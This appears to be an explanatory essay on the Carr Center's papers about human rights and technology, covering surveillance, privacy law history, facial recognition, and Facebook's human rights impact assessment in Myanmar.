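# The Carr Center's papers on AI, surveillance and algorithmic accountability

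## What are the Carr Center's technology papers, and why do they start from human rights?

The Carr Center for Human Rights Policy is a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of government. It opened in 1999 with an endowment from Greg Carr, an alumnus of the school. By its own account, it has worked on issues including genocide, torture, violence against women and human trafficking. It also publishes papers on how artificial intelligence, data collection and online platforms affect human rights. In April 2025, Spenner and Vidhun reported in *HKS Human Rights Hub Renamed Carr-Ryan Center After $10 Million Donation* that Harvard Kennedy School had renamed it the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights in honour of a $10 million gift from the venture capitalist Vincent Ryan. Many of the technology papers came out under the old name, and "Carr Center" is still the simplest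 name for their publisher.

The Carr Center calls its technology papers discussion papers. *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, by the Center's director, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2021), carries a notice that the views are the author's, that nobody has formally reviewed or approved the text, and that its purpose is to gather feedback and encourage debate. Barroso (2024) wrote *Artificial Intelligence* under the same notice while he was Chief Justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, so an author's eminence does not give a paper higher standing in the series.

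*Provocations for Human Rights & Technology* (Lehuedé, McPherson and Srinivasan, 2023) drew on projects at a research centre in Cambridge, England. Other authors in the series held the Center's Technology and Human Rights Fellowship, which for years brought together between 10 and 15 virtual fellows at a time. The fellowship lasts one academic year and carries no funding, according to the Carr-Ryan Center, and the fellows meet online twice a month. That suits people who already have jobs elsewhere, as the lists of fellows show. The 15 whom the Carr Center announced for 2024–25 included the technology director of a California civil liberties group, an official from the European Commission's competition directorate, a Turkish editor, a Ukrainian journalist, a former telephone engineer who runs a software watchdog and a diabetes specialist from the Mayo Clinic. A year later the Carr-Ryan Center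 added a former member of the Georgian parliament and a coordinator from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. Some authors are academics, but much of the series is written by people who litigate, campaign, report or regulate. They usually draw on law, philosophy and illustrative cases, and include less measurement than a computer scientist would want.

In 2024–25 the fellowship also adopted a theme, "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy: Who Knows, Who Decides?", and Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, joined Risse as a second director. "Surveillance capitalism" is her term for an economy that collects data about people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. She believes that no democracy can survive alongside it and wants it abolished, not just regulated. Applicants must now connect their projects to her work and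 to Risse's 2023 book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*. If many of the newer papers conclude that surveillance capitalism endangers democracy, their agreement is weaker evidence for that claim because the application requirements explain some of it.

### Why not ethics principles?

The argument for starting from human rights developed in opposition to another approach, the statement of AI ethics. Companies, governments and professional bodies published many such statements in the late 2010s. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared thirty-six prominent statements and found a growing consensus around eight themes, including privacy and accountability, according to the Social Science Research Council's notice of the study.

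Such agreement may be worth little. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine, where principles have worked better. Doctors share an aim, owe a duty to the patient, and answer to courts and licensing boards. They also have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into practice. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of this, and that the apparent consensus hides "deep political and normative disagreement". For instance, two firms can both promise fairness when one means equal error rates across racial groups and the other means that its software does not use race.

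*AI Principle Proliferation as a Crisis of Legitimacy*, a 2020 discussion paper by Carr Center fellow Mark Latonero, is about the growing number of AI principles. If anybody may issue principles, no set has authority over the rest, and a company can pick the one that suits it. Latonero had already proposed an alternative in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society. He suggested human rights as a "North Star" for developers, a source of "aspirational, normative, and legal guidance" that holds in every country.

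Chatham House, the London policy institute, says human rights have clarity, international acceptance, and existing mechanisms for oversight and accountability, which ethics principles lack. Human rights are clearer because courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and these bodies have examined whether particular interferences were lawful, necessary and proportionate, whereas a company can decide for itself what its privacy principle means. Donahoe and Metzger observe that none of the AI guidelines has anything near global support, while the human rights framework already has wide legitimacy. A person whose rights a government violates can often go to a court, a national human rights commission or a UN committee, but nobody can take a breach of an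 ethics charter to these bodies.

The argument is good, but it overstates how stark the choice is. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lane examined international, regional and national initiatives on AI and found that many of them increase legal certainty and partly make up for shortcomings in human rights law. If Lane is right, these initiatives provide some of the interpretation needed to apply a treaty from the 1960s to a dispute about an algorithm.

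### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

A more awkward objection is that companies have no obvious reason to care about human rights treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. A company cannot ratify the Covenant, yet in technology companies very often collect the data or write the ranking algorithms.

The usual reply is that governments have dealt with this. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie, a political scientist at the Kennedy School, had drafted as the UN's special representative. The Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* cites that unanimous agreement against the "myth" that human rights concern governments only. The thirty-one principles rest on three pillars:

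1. States have a duty to protect people against abuses by third parties, companies included. They do it through laws, regulators and courts. This duty follows from the treaties that states have already ratified, so the treaties reach companies indirectly.
2. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. At a minimum this covers the Universal Declaration of 1948, the two covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards.
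3. Victims must have access to a remedy, through courts, through other state bodies or through a complaints procedure that the company itself runs.

Under the second pillar, a company shows its respect for rights through human rights due diligence. Unlike investors' due diligence, this focuses on risks to other people rather than to the firm. The company assesses the actual and potential effects of its business on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and reports publicly on what it did. The process continues for as long as the business does, since a product that was harmless in one country may do damage in another. If a company cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to undo.

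How much a company must then do depends on its connection with the harm.

| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | An employer screens applicants with its own software, which marks down women | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | An email provider hands over account data that a government uses to jail dissidents | Stop contributing, press the other party to stop, and share in the remedy |
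| The harm is directly linked to its products or services | A firm buys labelled images from a contractor who, against the contract, passed the work to children | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

A company that is only linked to a harm did nothing to bring it about, so the principles do not require it to provide the remedy. A great deal of money therefore depends on the difference between contributing and being linked, which the principles do not clearly separate. Commenting in 2017 on how banks read the principles, Ruggie treated the difference as a continuum that depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the abuse, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. A vendor of surveillance software may begin as only linked to a police force's abuses and become a contributor if it learns of them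 and keeps servicing the system.

This answers the objection only in part. The Guiding Principles establish that companies have responsibilities which governments of every region have endorsed, and no corporate ethics charter can match that. But they create no new obligations in international law, and courts will not enforce due diligence unless a state has written it into its own statutes, as the European Union has begun to do. Lane concludes that further clarification is "badly needed", above all on the responsibilities of private businesses that develop AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, complains that AI governance has too many declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority, and his complaint seems to apply to the second pillar as well. For companies, human rights improve on ethics principles by offering a better-defined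 standard and a state with a duty to impose it, though whether the state does so is a political matter.

### Two attempts to rebuild the foundation

Some of the Center's authors think the framework itself needs work before anyone applies it to AI. Sabelo Mhlambi, who founded a company that develops AI for African languages, objects to the idea of a person he sees beneath it. In the abstract of his 2020 discussion paper, *From Rationality to Relationality*, which appears in The Living Library's notice of the paper, he argues that Western thought made rationality the essence of personhood and that AI inherited this assumption. He says the standard always excluded some people because of their race or sex, and that those exclusions shaped the data from which machines now learn. Because machines look rational, he adds, people overlook how uncritically the machines imitate the discrimination in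 their data.

Mhlambi would start instead from Ubuntu, a body of thought from sub-Saharan Africa whose well-known maxim is that a person is a person through other people. Wright (2020) summarizes the argument in *From Rationality to Relationality*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. People attain and maintain personhood by serving a community, and personhood rests on social progress, social harmony and human dignity, so damaging any of these harms persons. On this account, predictive policing separates an individual from the community and treats that individual as a set of data points, which weakens both. Mhlambi also describes data coloniality, in which companies seek new populations to draw data from, much as colonial powers sought new markets, and justify it in the name of computing, as those powers did in the name of progress.

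University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) examines whether the Ubuntu literature in general changes any rules, and identifies one real reframing, in consent and privacy. Data protection ordinarily depends on whether the individual agreed. A relational model takes into account that one person's agreement exposes others. Someone who uploads a genome, for example, also reveals something about every cousin, so individuals acting alone cannot fully exercise rights over data. In an interview publicised by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that building AI by seeking fairness and consensus will always be slow, and added, "But that's fine." Lehuedé and colleagues likewise call for "slow tech", drawing on projects that include a citizen health-data initiative in Eastern Africa.

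The problem is the idea that personhood can be lost. Someone who harms the community is, in the phrase Wright reports from the paper, "not a person", though still biologically human, and may become one again later. The Universal Declaration calls human rights inalienable so that no community can decide who has forfeited them. If personhood can be forfeited, a community could use it against a dissenter in the way that, by Mhlambi's account, Europeans used rationality. Mhlambi might answer that rights belong to the human being, and that "person" is a term of moral judgement which a wrongdoer loses. That would keep rights universal, but they would no longer be grounded in personhood. *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, a later paper that Mhlambi wrote with Simona Tiribelli (2023), is more cautious. It keeps autonomy as a principle of AI ethics and redefines it as something people have through their relations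 with others.

Risse keeps the individual as the holder of rights and asks what individuals now need protection against. He notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948, the year Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon published founding works of the information age, but that its drafters had in mind the abuses of an industrial, analogue world. People now spend much of their lives in systems that record what they do. They matter there both as knowers and as "knowns", and Risse calls the rights that protect them in both capacities epistemic rights. He distinguishes four roles, checks each against the Declaration, and asks what would secure people's welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government in that role.

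| Role | What the Declaration already has | What Risse would add |
|---|---|---|
| A person who seeks knowledge | Freedom of thought and expression; education | Digital literacy; action by governments and companies against systematic falsehood |
| A member of the group that upholds the rules of inquiry | Cultural rights; a share in scientific progress | A part in designing how society gathers and uses data |
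| A person about whom others know things | Privacy, honour and reputation | Protection of personal data; safeguards against deepfakes |
| A member of the group whose data form patterns | Nothing | Substantial control over collected data |

Risse regards the entry in the last row as the most important genuine addition to existing human rights, and it is the most original part of the paper. Privacy protects people against disclosure of facts about them. It does little when a company infers a person's illness from the shopping habits of a million strangers, none of whom revealed anything about that person. Mhlambi, starting from Ubuntu, finds the same weakness in individual privacy. Their agreement makes the criticism somewhat more credible because they start from such different positions.

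Risse leaves the new right vague, however. He says that control over data must be "broadly shared" but not who would exercise it, whether a regulator, a data trust or the voters. His cautionary example is China, which rebuilt party rule around mass data collection while the democracies, in his telling, drifted into surveillance capitalism. Moving data from companies to a government could therefore make matters worse unless control is broadly shared in practice. The proposed action against falsehood raises a similar worry. A state with a duty to suppress systematic untruth could use that duty as an excuse to suppress its critics, and Risse does not explain how it would fit with freedom of expression.

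Risse also openly acknowledges that he does not try to prove that epistemic rights can be human rights. He considers it plausible because knowledge matters so much to human life. A sceptic will reply that many important things are not human rights, and that each addition to the list weakens the others. In another discussion paper, *Rights, Systematicity, and Misinformation*, Matthew MacDonald, a fellow in 2022–23, makes an argument that could fill this gap. MacDonald argues that new rights can emerge when a serious hazard becomes more systematic, and applies this test to hateful misinformation. Large-scale inference from pooled data seems to meet the test more easily. The vocabulary of epistemic rights has meanwhile spread beyond Harvard. *Epistemic Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, lists equal access to truthful information about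 AI and equal opportunities to understand it and to influence decisions about it.

Jurists commonly sort human rights into three generations: civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and the collective rights of peoples. Risse places epistemic rights in a fourth generation, which concerns the relation between human beings and entities of equal or greater intelligence. Existing rights protect "each of us from the rest of us", but he argues that if machines come to surpass people, people will also need a right to go on exercising a distinctively human intelligence. To explain why a superior mind should respect that right, Risse turns to philosophers who defended the worth of human life in a universe without God. Bertrand Russell found that worth in the freedom of human thought, and Ronald Dworkin found it in the evolution and care that go into each life. But Russell argues from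 a human standpoint, which a machine need not share, and a machine would first have to accept Dworkin's claim that life has objective value. Risse concludes that "we must hope" such arguments persuade.

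## What do the papers say about surveillance, facial recognition and personal data?

Risse proposes a new right as the remedy for mass data collection, but Nicole Ozer believes that Americans had worked out most of what they needed by 1972 and then failed to keep it. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) explains how that happened and how campaigners might reverse it. Ozer writes as a participant, having founded the technology programme at the northern Californian branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and worked on these issues since the early 2000s.

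She criticises notice and choice, the approach that lets an organisation collect data about people once it has told them and they have agreed or not objected. Most American privacy law now works this way.

### The calls to limit collection

In the late 1960s, a proposal for a National Data Center led American lawyers to ask how computers would affect privacy. At a 1968 symposium, the ACLU's director, John Pemberton, said people could no longer rely on corporate and government inefficiency to protect them. Arthur Miller, then a law professor at Michigan, also spoke there and said the law needed "controls on input" before anything else. Falling computing costs would soon make it economical to collect everything, and he thought some data were too sensitive for anyone to collect.

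When Senator Sam Ervin held hearings on federal data banks in 1971, Computer People for Peace, a group of computer industry workers, submitted a list of rules. Anyone who wanted information would have to prove a need for it, nobody could lose a public or private service for refusing to hand over personal data, and records would expire after a fixed time. Unlike notice and choice, these rules put the work of protecting personal data on the collector instead of the individual.

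Ozer describes an unusual alliance behind such ideas. Black, feminist and antiwar groups knew or suspected that the FBI was watching them, while wealthy people resented having to report their financial dealings to the government. The extent of wider public support is less clear. She cites a finding that only about a third of Americans were concerned about invasions of privacy in 1971.

California acted first, in November 1972, when 62.9% of its voters approved an amendment that added privacy to the inalienable rights in the state constitution, alongside life, liberty and property. The right binds businesses as well as the government. It covers informational privacy (the records others hold about a person) and autonomy privacy (decisions about one's own life and body). According to the ballot argument, the amendment would stop government and business from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary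 information" and from using information gathered for one purpose for another. Only a "compelling public need" could justify an exception. Ozer calls it the last truly comprehensive privacy law in the United States. But nearly all this detail comes from the ballot argument. The constitution itself only lists "privacy", so judges have to work out the rest.

### The turn to notice and choice

Ozer blames the change of direction on what she calls three W's: the War on Drugs, Alan Westin and Willis Ware.

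The first is that activists who might have pressed for privacy law spent their time fighting new surveillance laws instead. From 1968, conservative politicians recast their opposition to civil rights as a campaign against crime, and that year's Safe Streets Act expanded policing and surveillance.

Westin, whom some call the father of modern privacy law, warned in 1967 that institutions would never attack privacy openly, but would find it less important than society's needs in one area after another. By 1972, in *Databanks in a Free Society*, he himself accepted a "need for data" and proposed procedural safeguards instead of limits. Critics such as James Rule replied that such safeguards could make intrusive systems look legitimate.

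Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, chaired a federal advisory committee that met in 1972 and 1973. Its members discussed how poor people find it harder than others to protect their privacy because they cannot refuse a welfare office's questions. One member, Juan Anglero, complained that everybody talked about procedures but nobody told him why the information was being gathered. Yet the committee settled on the Fair Information Principles, under which organisations should be open about their records, let people see and correct them, limit secondary uses and answer for how they handle the data. The committee admitted that these principles could not determine in advance which data anyone should record. Ware said later that he had wanted solutions that would be acceptable in the real world.

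Congress then adopted only part of the plan. The Privacy Act of 1974, a compromise with the Ford White House, covered federal agencies and left rules for business to another commission. That commission, with Ware as vice-chair, reported in 1977 that cost to business was the "most compelling competing interest" and proposed no meaningful rules for companies.

Ozer argues that this left people without power because a right to be told is of little use to someone who cannot refuse. The company writes the terms and sets the default to "agree", and psychologists have found that people underestimate how hard it is to say no. People also cannot bargain with a company they have never dealt with. In the Carr-Ryan Center's *Data Privacy Day* collection of January 2026, Lisa LeVasseur reports that nearly 48,000 mobile apps share data with TikTok through its software kit, so a person who has never opened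 TikTok may still be sending it information.

Some of Ozer's evidence complicates her account. Miller, her strongest source for controls on input, sat on Ware's committee and hoped that its safeguards would at least stop the problem from growing. The committee also wanted enforceable law to bind companies to its principles, but that never happened. Because the United States did not apply procedural rules to everyone and enforce them, the 1970s do not show that such rules fail.

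### What the California right has achieved

In *White v. Davis* (1975), the California Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles police operation that infiltrated university classes to compile dossiers on students and professors. The court held that such spying violated the new right on its face and that only a compelling interest could justify it.

In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), a case about drug testing of college athletes, the court confirmed that the right binds private bodies but required claimants to first establish a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances and a serious invasion. It also no longer required defendants to show a compelling interest in every case. Ozer connects the ruling to the War on Drugs. In 1986 voters had removed three justices after a campaign that called them soft on crime, and their replacements gave the court a conservative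 majority. She believes *Hill* made the right very difficult to enforce.

The expectation test seems particularly ill suited to data collection. As companies collect more data, people can reasonably expect less privacy, so the test gives them less protection from the collection it was meant to restrain.

Google and Facebook both grew in California, whose constitution was the only one in America that was meant to stop businesses from stockpiling personal information. That is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the 1972 amendment elsewhere. Ozer can fairly reply that *Hill* had weakened the right before either company existed. But if a broad right depends so much on how judges interpret it, a new one would need to spell out much more of its meaning in the text.

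### Would limits on collection work better than consent?

Ozer wants substantive local, state and national rules for how companies and governments build and use AI. She wants the people most affected to take part in the decisions, and impact assessments to examine whether a system's risks outweigh its benefits. She would ban using AI to make high-stakes decisions in criminal justice, immigration or policing, or to carry out face surveillance or other biometric surveillance.

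Much of the rest of the paper covers how to win such laws. She thinks privacy campaigners have become better at forming coalitions but are worse than their opponents at telling a story. She says industry has five stock replies: technology is good for the world, its critics are Luddites, it is inevitable, it is too complicated for ordinary people, and, when those fail, it is a neutral tool whose makers bear no responsibility. Campaigners tend to water down a proposal when a legislator calls it unreasonable, but she thinks they should build more support and come back. She also asks funders to pay for lasting organisations and asks universities to train people across law, policy and computing.

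Her model is the campaign against face surveillance, which she helped to lead. In 2018 her ACLU team revealed that Amazon was marketing its Rekognition software to the police, and more than 85 organisations joined the opposition. By her count, twenty local bans followed, and Amazon, IBM and Microsoft suspended sales. The record is impressive, but the bans concern one conspicuous technology in government hands. A general limit on collection would also have to cover a shop's purchase records, which frighten people much less than a camera that can identify them.

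Unlike consent, limits work whether or not anyone reads the notice. They also protect people from the government, because the police can't get data from a company that never collected it. Shattuck and Risse (2021), in *Reimagining Rights and Responsibilities in the United States*, describe defenders of privacy as fighting a "two-front war" against private industry and law enforcement, under a Constitution that gives privacy no clear protection. The third-party doctrine connects the two fronts. As *Put the Katz Back in the Bag* (2025) explains, information that a person shares with others loses constitutional protection under this doctrine, and nearly all personal information now passes through some company. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone location records, but the doctrine survives.

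*Privacy, Practice, and Performance* counts more than fifty American proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in three recent years, nearly all of which combine individual rights with internal compliance by companies. California has since made it very easy for individuals to exercise their deletion rights. Since 1 January 2026, residents have been able to send a single request to every eligible data broker registered in the state, of which there are around 545. Payas Parab writes in the Carr-Ryan Center collection that more than 155,000 people had signed up by 20 January. That is a quick start for a new service, but it is about 0.4% of the state's population.

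Limits on data collection are hard to write because they must define what is unnecessary. An advertising company will say it needs all the data because it sells predictions. A statute would have to tie collection to the service the customer asked for, and somebody would have to enforce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* criticises American privacy bills for relying on individuals to assert their rights, and calls for more effective public enforcement.

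Enforcement may matter more than Ozer's contrast between substance and procedure suggests. One victory she lists is a settlement with Clearview AI, which, according to the AI Now Institute (2023), took three billion labelled face images from the web without consent and used them to build surveillance tools. The ACLU won the settlement under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before taking someone's faceprint and lets individuals sue for damages. Requiring consent worked there because Clearview had never asked for it and because breaking the law was expensive. Limits on collection look like the better rule where people do not know who holds their data or cannot realistically refuse, but a weakly enforced limit could easily achieve less than the Illinois law has.

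### Checking a face and searching for one

Clearview's product identifies people, which is different from verifying who they are. Both tasks use software that turns a photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. Verification compares that template with the template of the person someone claims to be, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner, while identification compares it with every template in a database. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2025) gives facial recognition in school lunch queues as its example of verification and the surveillance of supermarket shoppers as its example of identification.

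The difference affects errors as well as privacy. If software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *p*, a search through *N* faces will produce about *N* × *p* false matches. Suppose *p* is one in 100,000. A bank that checks a customer against one passport photograph will let through one impostor in 100,000, but a search of three billion faces with the same software will return about 30,000 wrong people. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false matches but misses more true ones.

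In *The Ethical Use of Personal Data to Build Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2020), Neal Cohen uses remote identity checks as his case study. These checks compare a new customer's face with an identity document over the internet. Cohen asks how developers build such a system and how that affects the people whose data they use. When he wrote the paper, he was a Carr Center fellow and director of privacy at Onfido, a company that sells these checks.

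According to Biometric Update's *Privacy as a human right gets lip service*, his main point is that people debating harmful uses of AI have neglected the harm done in building it. A facial recognition system must be trained on many varied faces to work in the real world. Developers often get these images from third parties, so the people in them never deal with the engineers and cannot control how their images are used. Each firm in the chain passes responsibility to the next, and hardly anyone enforces the privacy clauses in their contracts. Using people's images without their consent had become normal as datasets grew. Tech Brew (2021) describes a review of more than 130 facial recognition datasets, which found that early researchers asked their subjects for permission, while those of the 2000s took pictures from photo-sharing sites without asking.

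Facial recognition software trained on few dark-skinned or elderly faces will tend to make more mistakes on them, and a person whom an identity check wrongly rejects may be unable to open a bank account. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (2022), by the legal scholar Alice Xiang, shows that reducing this bias can require collecting data in ways that privacy rules discourage. IBM ran into this conflict with Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs it took from Flickr. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts that the photographs had open copyright licences, but that plaintiffs in a class action said they had never agreed to help train facial recognition. The firm adds that developers also need labels for race or gender, since without them nobody can tell whether a dataset is diverse. These labels are more sensitive than the photographs.

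Cohen proposes three principles. Where people cannot opt in, developers should use their data only if the technology meets "a legitimate societal need". People should have the information and means to make decisions about their data at each stage. Developers should also build secure systems that let individuals manage their own data.

Cohen's first principle deserves suspicion because his employer, Onfido, had a direct interest in it. An identity-checking company will naturally regard fraud prevention as a legitimate need, and the principle would then let it proceed without an opt-in. In techUK's *How AI is being used to verify real identities online* (2022), Onfido says that it uses personal data from its checks to test and improve its algorithms, and calls this use fundamental to innovation. Onfido also reports that the UK's data regulator accepted that biometric data used for training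 is exempt from the heightened restrictions of data protection law, as long as the training doesn't require uniquely identifying anyone. Cohen may still be right, and he knew the supply chain from working in it, but someone other than the developer should judge whether the need is legitimate.

The effects of better accuracy also depend on how facial recognition is used. In verification, better performance on dark skin means that fewer people are shut out of a service they want. In police identification, it spares some people a wrongful arrest but also makes the surveillance of everyone more effective. Ozer would not accept any improvement in accuracy as a reason to permit police identification. However, the same trained network can produce templates for either task, so a person who consents to help build an identity check may also be helping to build a search engine for faces.

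Barroso takes a milder position than Ozer. He writes that police use facial recognition and tracking to fight crime, but that the risks of abuse are very high, above all under authoritarian governments. He cites the Brazilian state of Sergipe, which suspended its system after a fan was arbitrarily detained in a football stadium. He argues that invasive surveillance must be "strictly restricted and controlled", and that AI must not use personal data without explicit consent. He does not say which crimes would justify a search, who would authorise one or how long the police could keep the images. Ozer has lost faith in explicit consent, and it does not protect a football crowd, because fans can refuse the camera only by staying at home.

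### Abolish, build or measure

At a Center panel in autumn 2025, reported by Meg Foley Yoder, three prominent critics of the technology industry disagreed about what to do. Zuboff wanted to abolish surveillance capitalism, starting with the secret mass extraction of data and companies' claim to own it. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wanted institutional measures, including public AI laboratories, a national register of high-risk systems, independent auditing and stronger privacy for workers under automated management. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who audits algorithms, wanted measurement, and said algorithms need instruments just as a plane needs a cockpit.

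The papers differ over whether the present system can be made safe. People who propose a register or an audit accept that some version of the system should keep running, but Zuboff wants the extraction of behavioural data abolished. O'Neil partly concedes Zuboff's point, because she said that an algorithm can treat every group equally and still be terrible for all of them if it damages democracy. An audit for discrimination would pass such an algorithm. Nelson suggested a "democratic innovation index" to show whether a technology expands or undermines civic capacity, but somebody would first have to work out how to measure that. Zuboff's proposal leaves unclear what counts as extraction. Banks study customers' behaviour to detect fraud, and navigation apps track phones to find traffic jams. Legislators would have to decide whether an abolition law covers these uses, and the resulting rules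 would probably look a lot like the limits on collection that Miller wanted in 1968.

To support her case, Zuboff said that the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 51% in 2004 to 28% in 2024 while surveillance capitalism spread, and she described the relationship as "causality."

Two trends over the same twenty years cannot establish that. Yoder gives no source for the percentages, but the 2024 figure matches the count of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that classifies political systems. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and V-Dem no longer classes it as a democracy, which accounts for most of the 23-point fall. A causal explanation would have to account for India in particular, and for why Denmark and Norway, which went online early and thoroughly, are still among the strongest democracies.

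Better evidence would come from comparing places that got advertising-funded platforms earlier or later for reasons unrelated to politics, such as terrain that delayed mobile coverage. If democracy weakened first where the platforms arrived first, that would be some evidence that they contributed. Researchers would still need to separate the effects of data extraction from those of everything else that came with smartphones. They would also need to rule out the 2008 financial crisis, military coups and cases where governments were already turning authoritarian and bought surveillance tools afterwards. Surveillance capitalism plausibly did some of the damage, but how much is unknown. Zuboff's argument for abolition does not really depend on the amount, because if secret mass extraction violates people's privacy, that is a reason to stop it even where democracy is healthy.

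### Spyware, emergencies and invented images

In a January 2026 essay, Zuboff objects to the phrase "data protection" because, she argues, it directs attention to how companies guard data and away from why they produced it. She is encouraged by a survey of more than five thousand people aged 16 to 24 in five countries, in which, she writes, 88.8% ranked privacy as the most important of ten human rights. So high a share would be extraordinary if respondents had ranked the rights against each other. It is easier to believe if they rated each right separately and 88.8% called privacy important.

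Other commentaries in the Carr-Ryan Center collection raise problems that limiting corporate data collection would not solve. Governments loosen privacy rules for the duration of a crisis, and Nona Mamulashvili asks what happens when pandemic, war and cyberattack run together and no moment feels like "after". Her question suggests that emergency powers need a fixed expiry date, since the crisis may continue indefinitely. Odanga Madung proposes a right "not to be generated", after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women and children. This argument is new because the harm requires no hidden store of data, only a photograph that the victim may have published willingly, and the resulting image is false.

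Notice and choice applies even less to spyware, because the attacker breaks into the phone and takes data its owner never gave to anyone. Jonathan Rozen, a fellow who writes about attacks on the press, quotes the Salvadoran journalist Julia Gavarrete, who said that after spyware targeted her and her colleagues, they changed how they spoke by phone to their families and sources. The state may be the customer, so the remedy has to come from courts, legislatures and other governments. In a later commentary, Rozen followed cases in Poland, Greece and Angola, and reported that American lawmakers were asking why people had been removed from a US sanctions list meant to curb the spyware trade.

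## How do the papers propose to hold companies to account for algorithms and platforms?

Ozer's limits on data collection would have helped the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, only indirectly, because the people who vilified them on Facebook posted willingly and wanted as many readers as possible. In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021), Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, a human rights lawyer, ask how Facebook could have known what its product would do there. They focus on the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a study of how a company's product or conduct affects the rights defined in international law. Companies use HRIAs for the due diligence expected of them under the UN Guiding Principles, and Facebook commissioned one on Myanmar. Latonero and Agarwal think it failed, and they use its failures to develop a better method.

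### Facebook in Myanmar

Under military rule, only about 1% of Myanmar's people used the internet. The government then opened the telecoms market, and mobile access reached 56% in 2015. Facebook became popular from 2013 and grew into the country's main source of news. The *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) puts the number of Facebook users in January 2018 at about 20 million, the same as the number of internet users. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and some also set up the customer's account. Facebook had no staff or office in the country.

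The Rohingya were in danger long before this. Successive governments had denied them citizenship and restricted their movement, work and schooling. Army officers, officials and prominent Buddhist monks now used Facebook to spread invented stories about them. Local groups warned the company about this, and BSR dates the first complaints to 2012. Between 2015 and 2017, civil society leaders visited Facebook's Californian headquarters several times and compared the posts to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly", said the founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon.

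More than 650,000 Rohingya fled after soldiers burned their villages and carried out widespread killings and rapes. In April 2018 (Latonero and Agarwal's main text wrongly has 2019), local organisations wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg about messages that had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents. That August, a UN fact-finding mission called for the prosecution of Myanmar's generals for genocide. Its detailed report of more than 400 pages cites many Facebook posts by officials and community leaders. The investigators recommended that social media companies assess their impact on human rights before entering any market with ethnic or religious tensions. They also asked for independent research into how far Facebook had led to violence, which nobody had measured.

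### What BSR examined

BSR worked on the study from May to September 2018, so Latonero and Agarwal are wrong to say that Facebook commissioned it after the UN investigators had reported. Facebook paid for the study and commented on it, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed, and consulted around 60 people. They rated each risk by severity, as the Guiding Principles define it, and also considered how likely the risk was over five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much influence the company had.

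Latonero and Agarwal's more technical criticism concerns News Feed, the stream of posts that a Facebook user sees. An algorithm predicts which posts will hold a person's attention or draw likes, comments and shares, and puts those near the top. This helps Facebook sell advertising, but it can also spread lurid falsehoods further, because they hold attention too. Latonero and Agarwal rightly object that BSR did not examine this effect. BSR calls News Feed "algorithmically ranked" in a list of products and notes that Facebook moves misinformation down the feed instead of deleting it, but does not consider whether the ranking had moved hateful posts up. It does recommend that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, but that leaves the most important question to the company under assessment.

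News Feed's ranking may have contributed less to the spread of posts and rumours in Myanmar than critics expect. BSR reports that most people there shared a post by copying and pasting its text, and that rumours also travelled through secret groups and Messenger. The messages in the April 2018 letter had circulated on Messenger, which News Feed's ranking does not affect. Latonero and Agarwal offer no evidence from Myanmar of how much ranking contributed to the spread.

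They also argue that any assessment in Myanmar should have started with the treatment of the Rohingya, since the Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first. BSR mentions the Rohingya twice in the body of its report, once as an example of a minority without citizenship and once in summarising the UN findings. Its table on discrimination covers "ethnic minorities" in general. BSR explains that it was not on a fact-finding mission and refers readers to other organisations for the country's human rights record. It could fairly leave out the history for that reason, but it should still have named the Rohingya when rating the risk of discrimination, because they had just suffered the worst of it.

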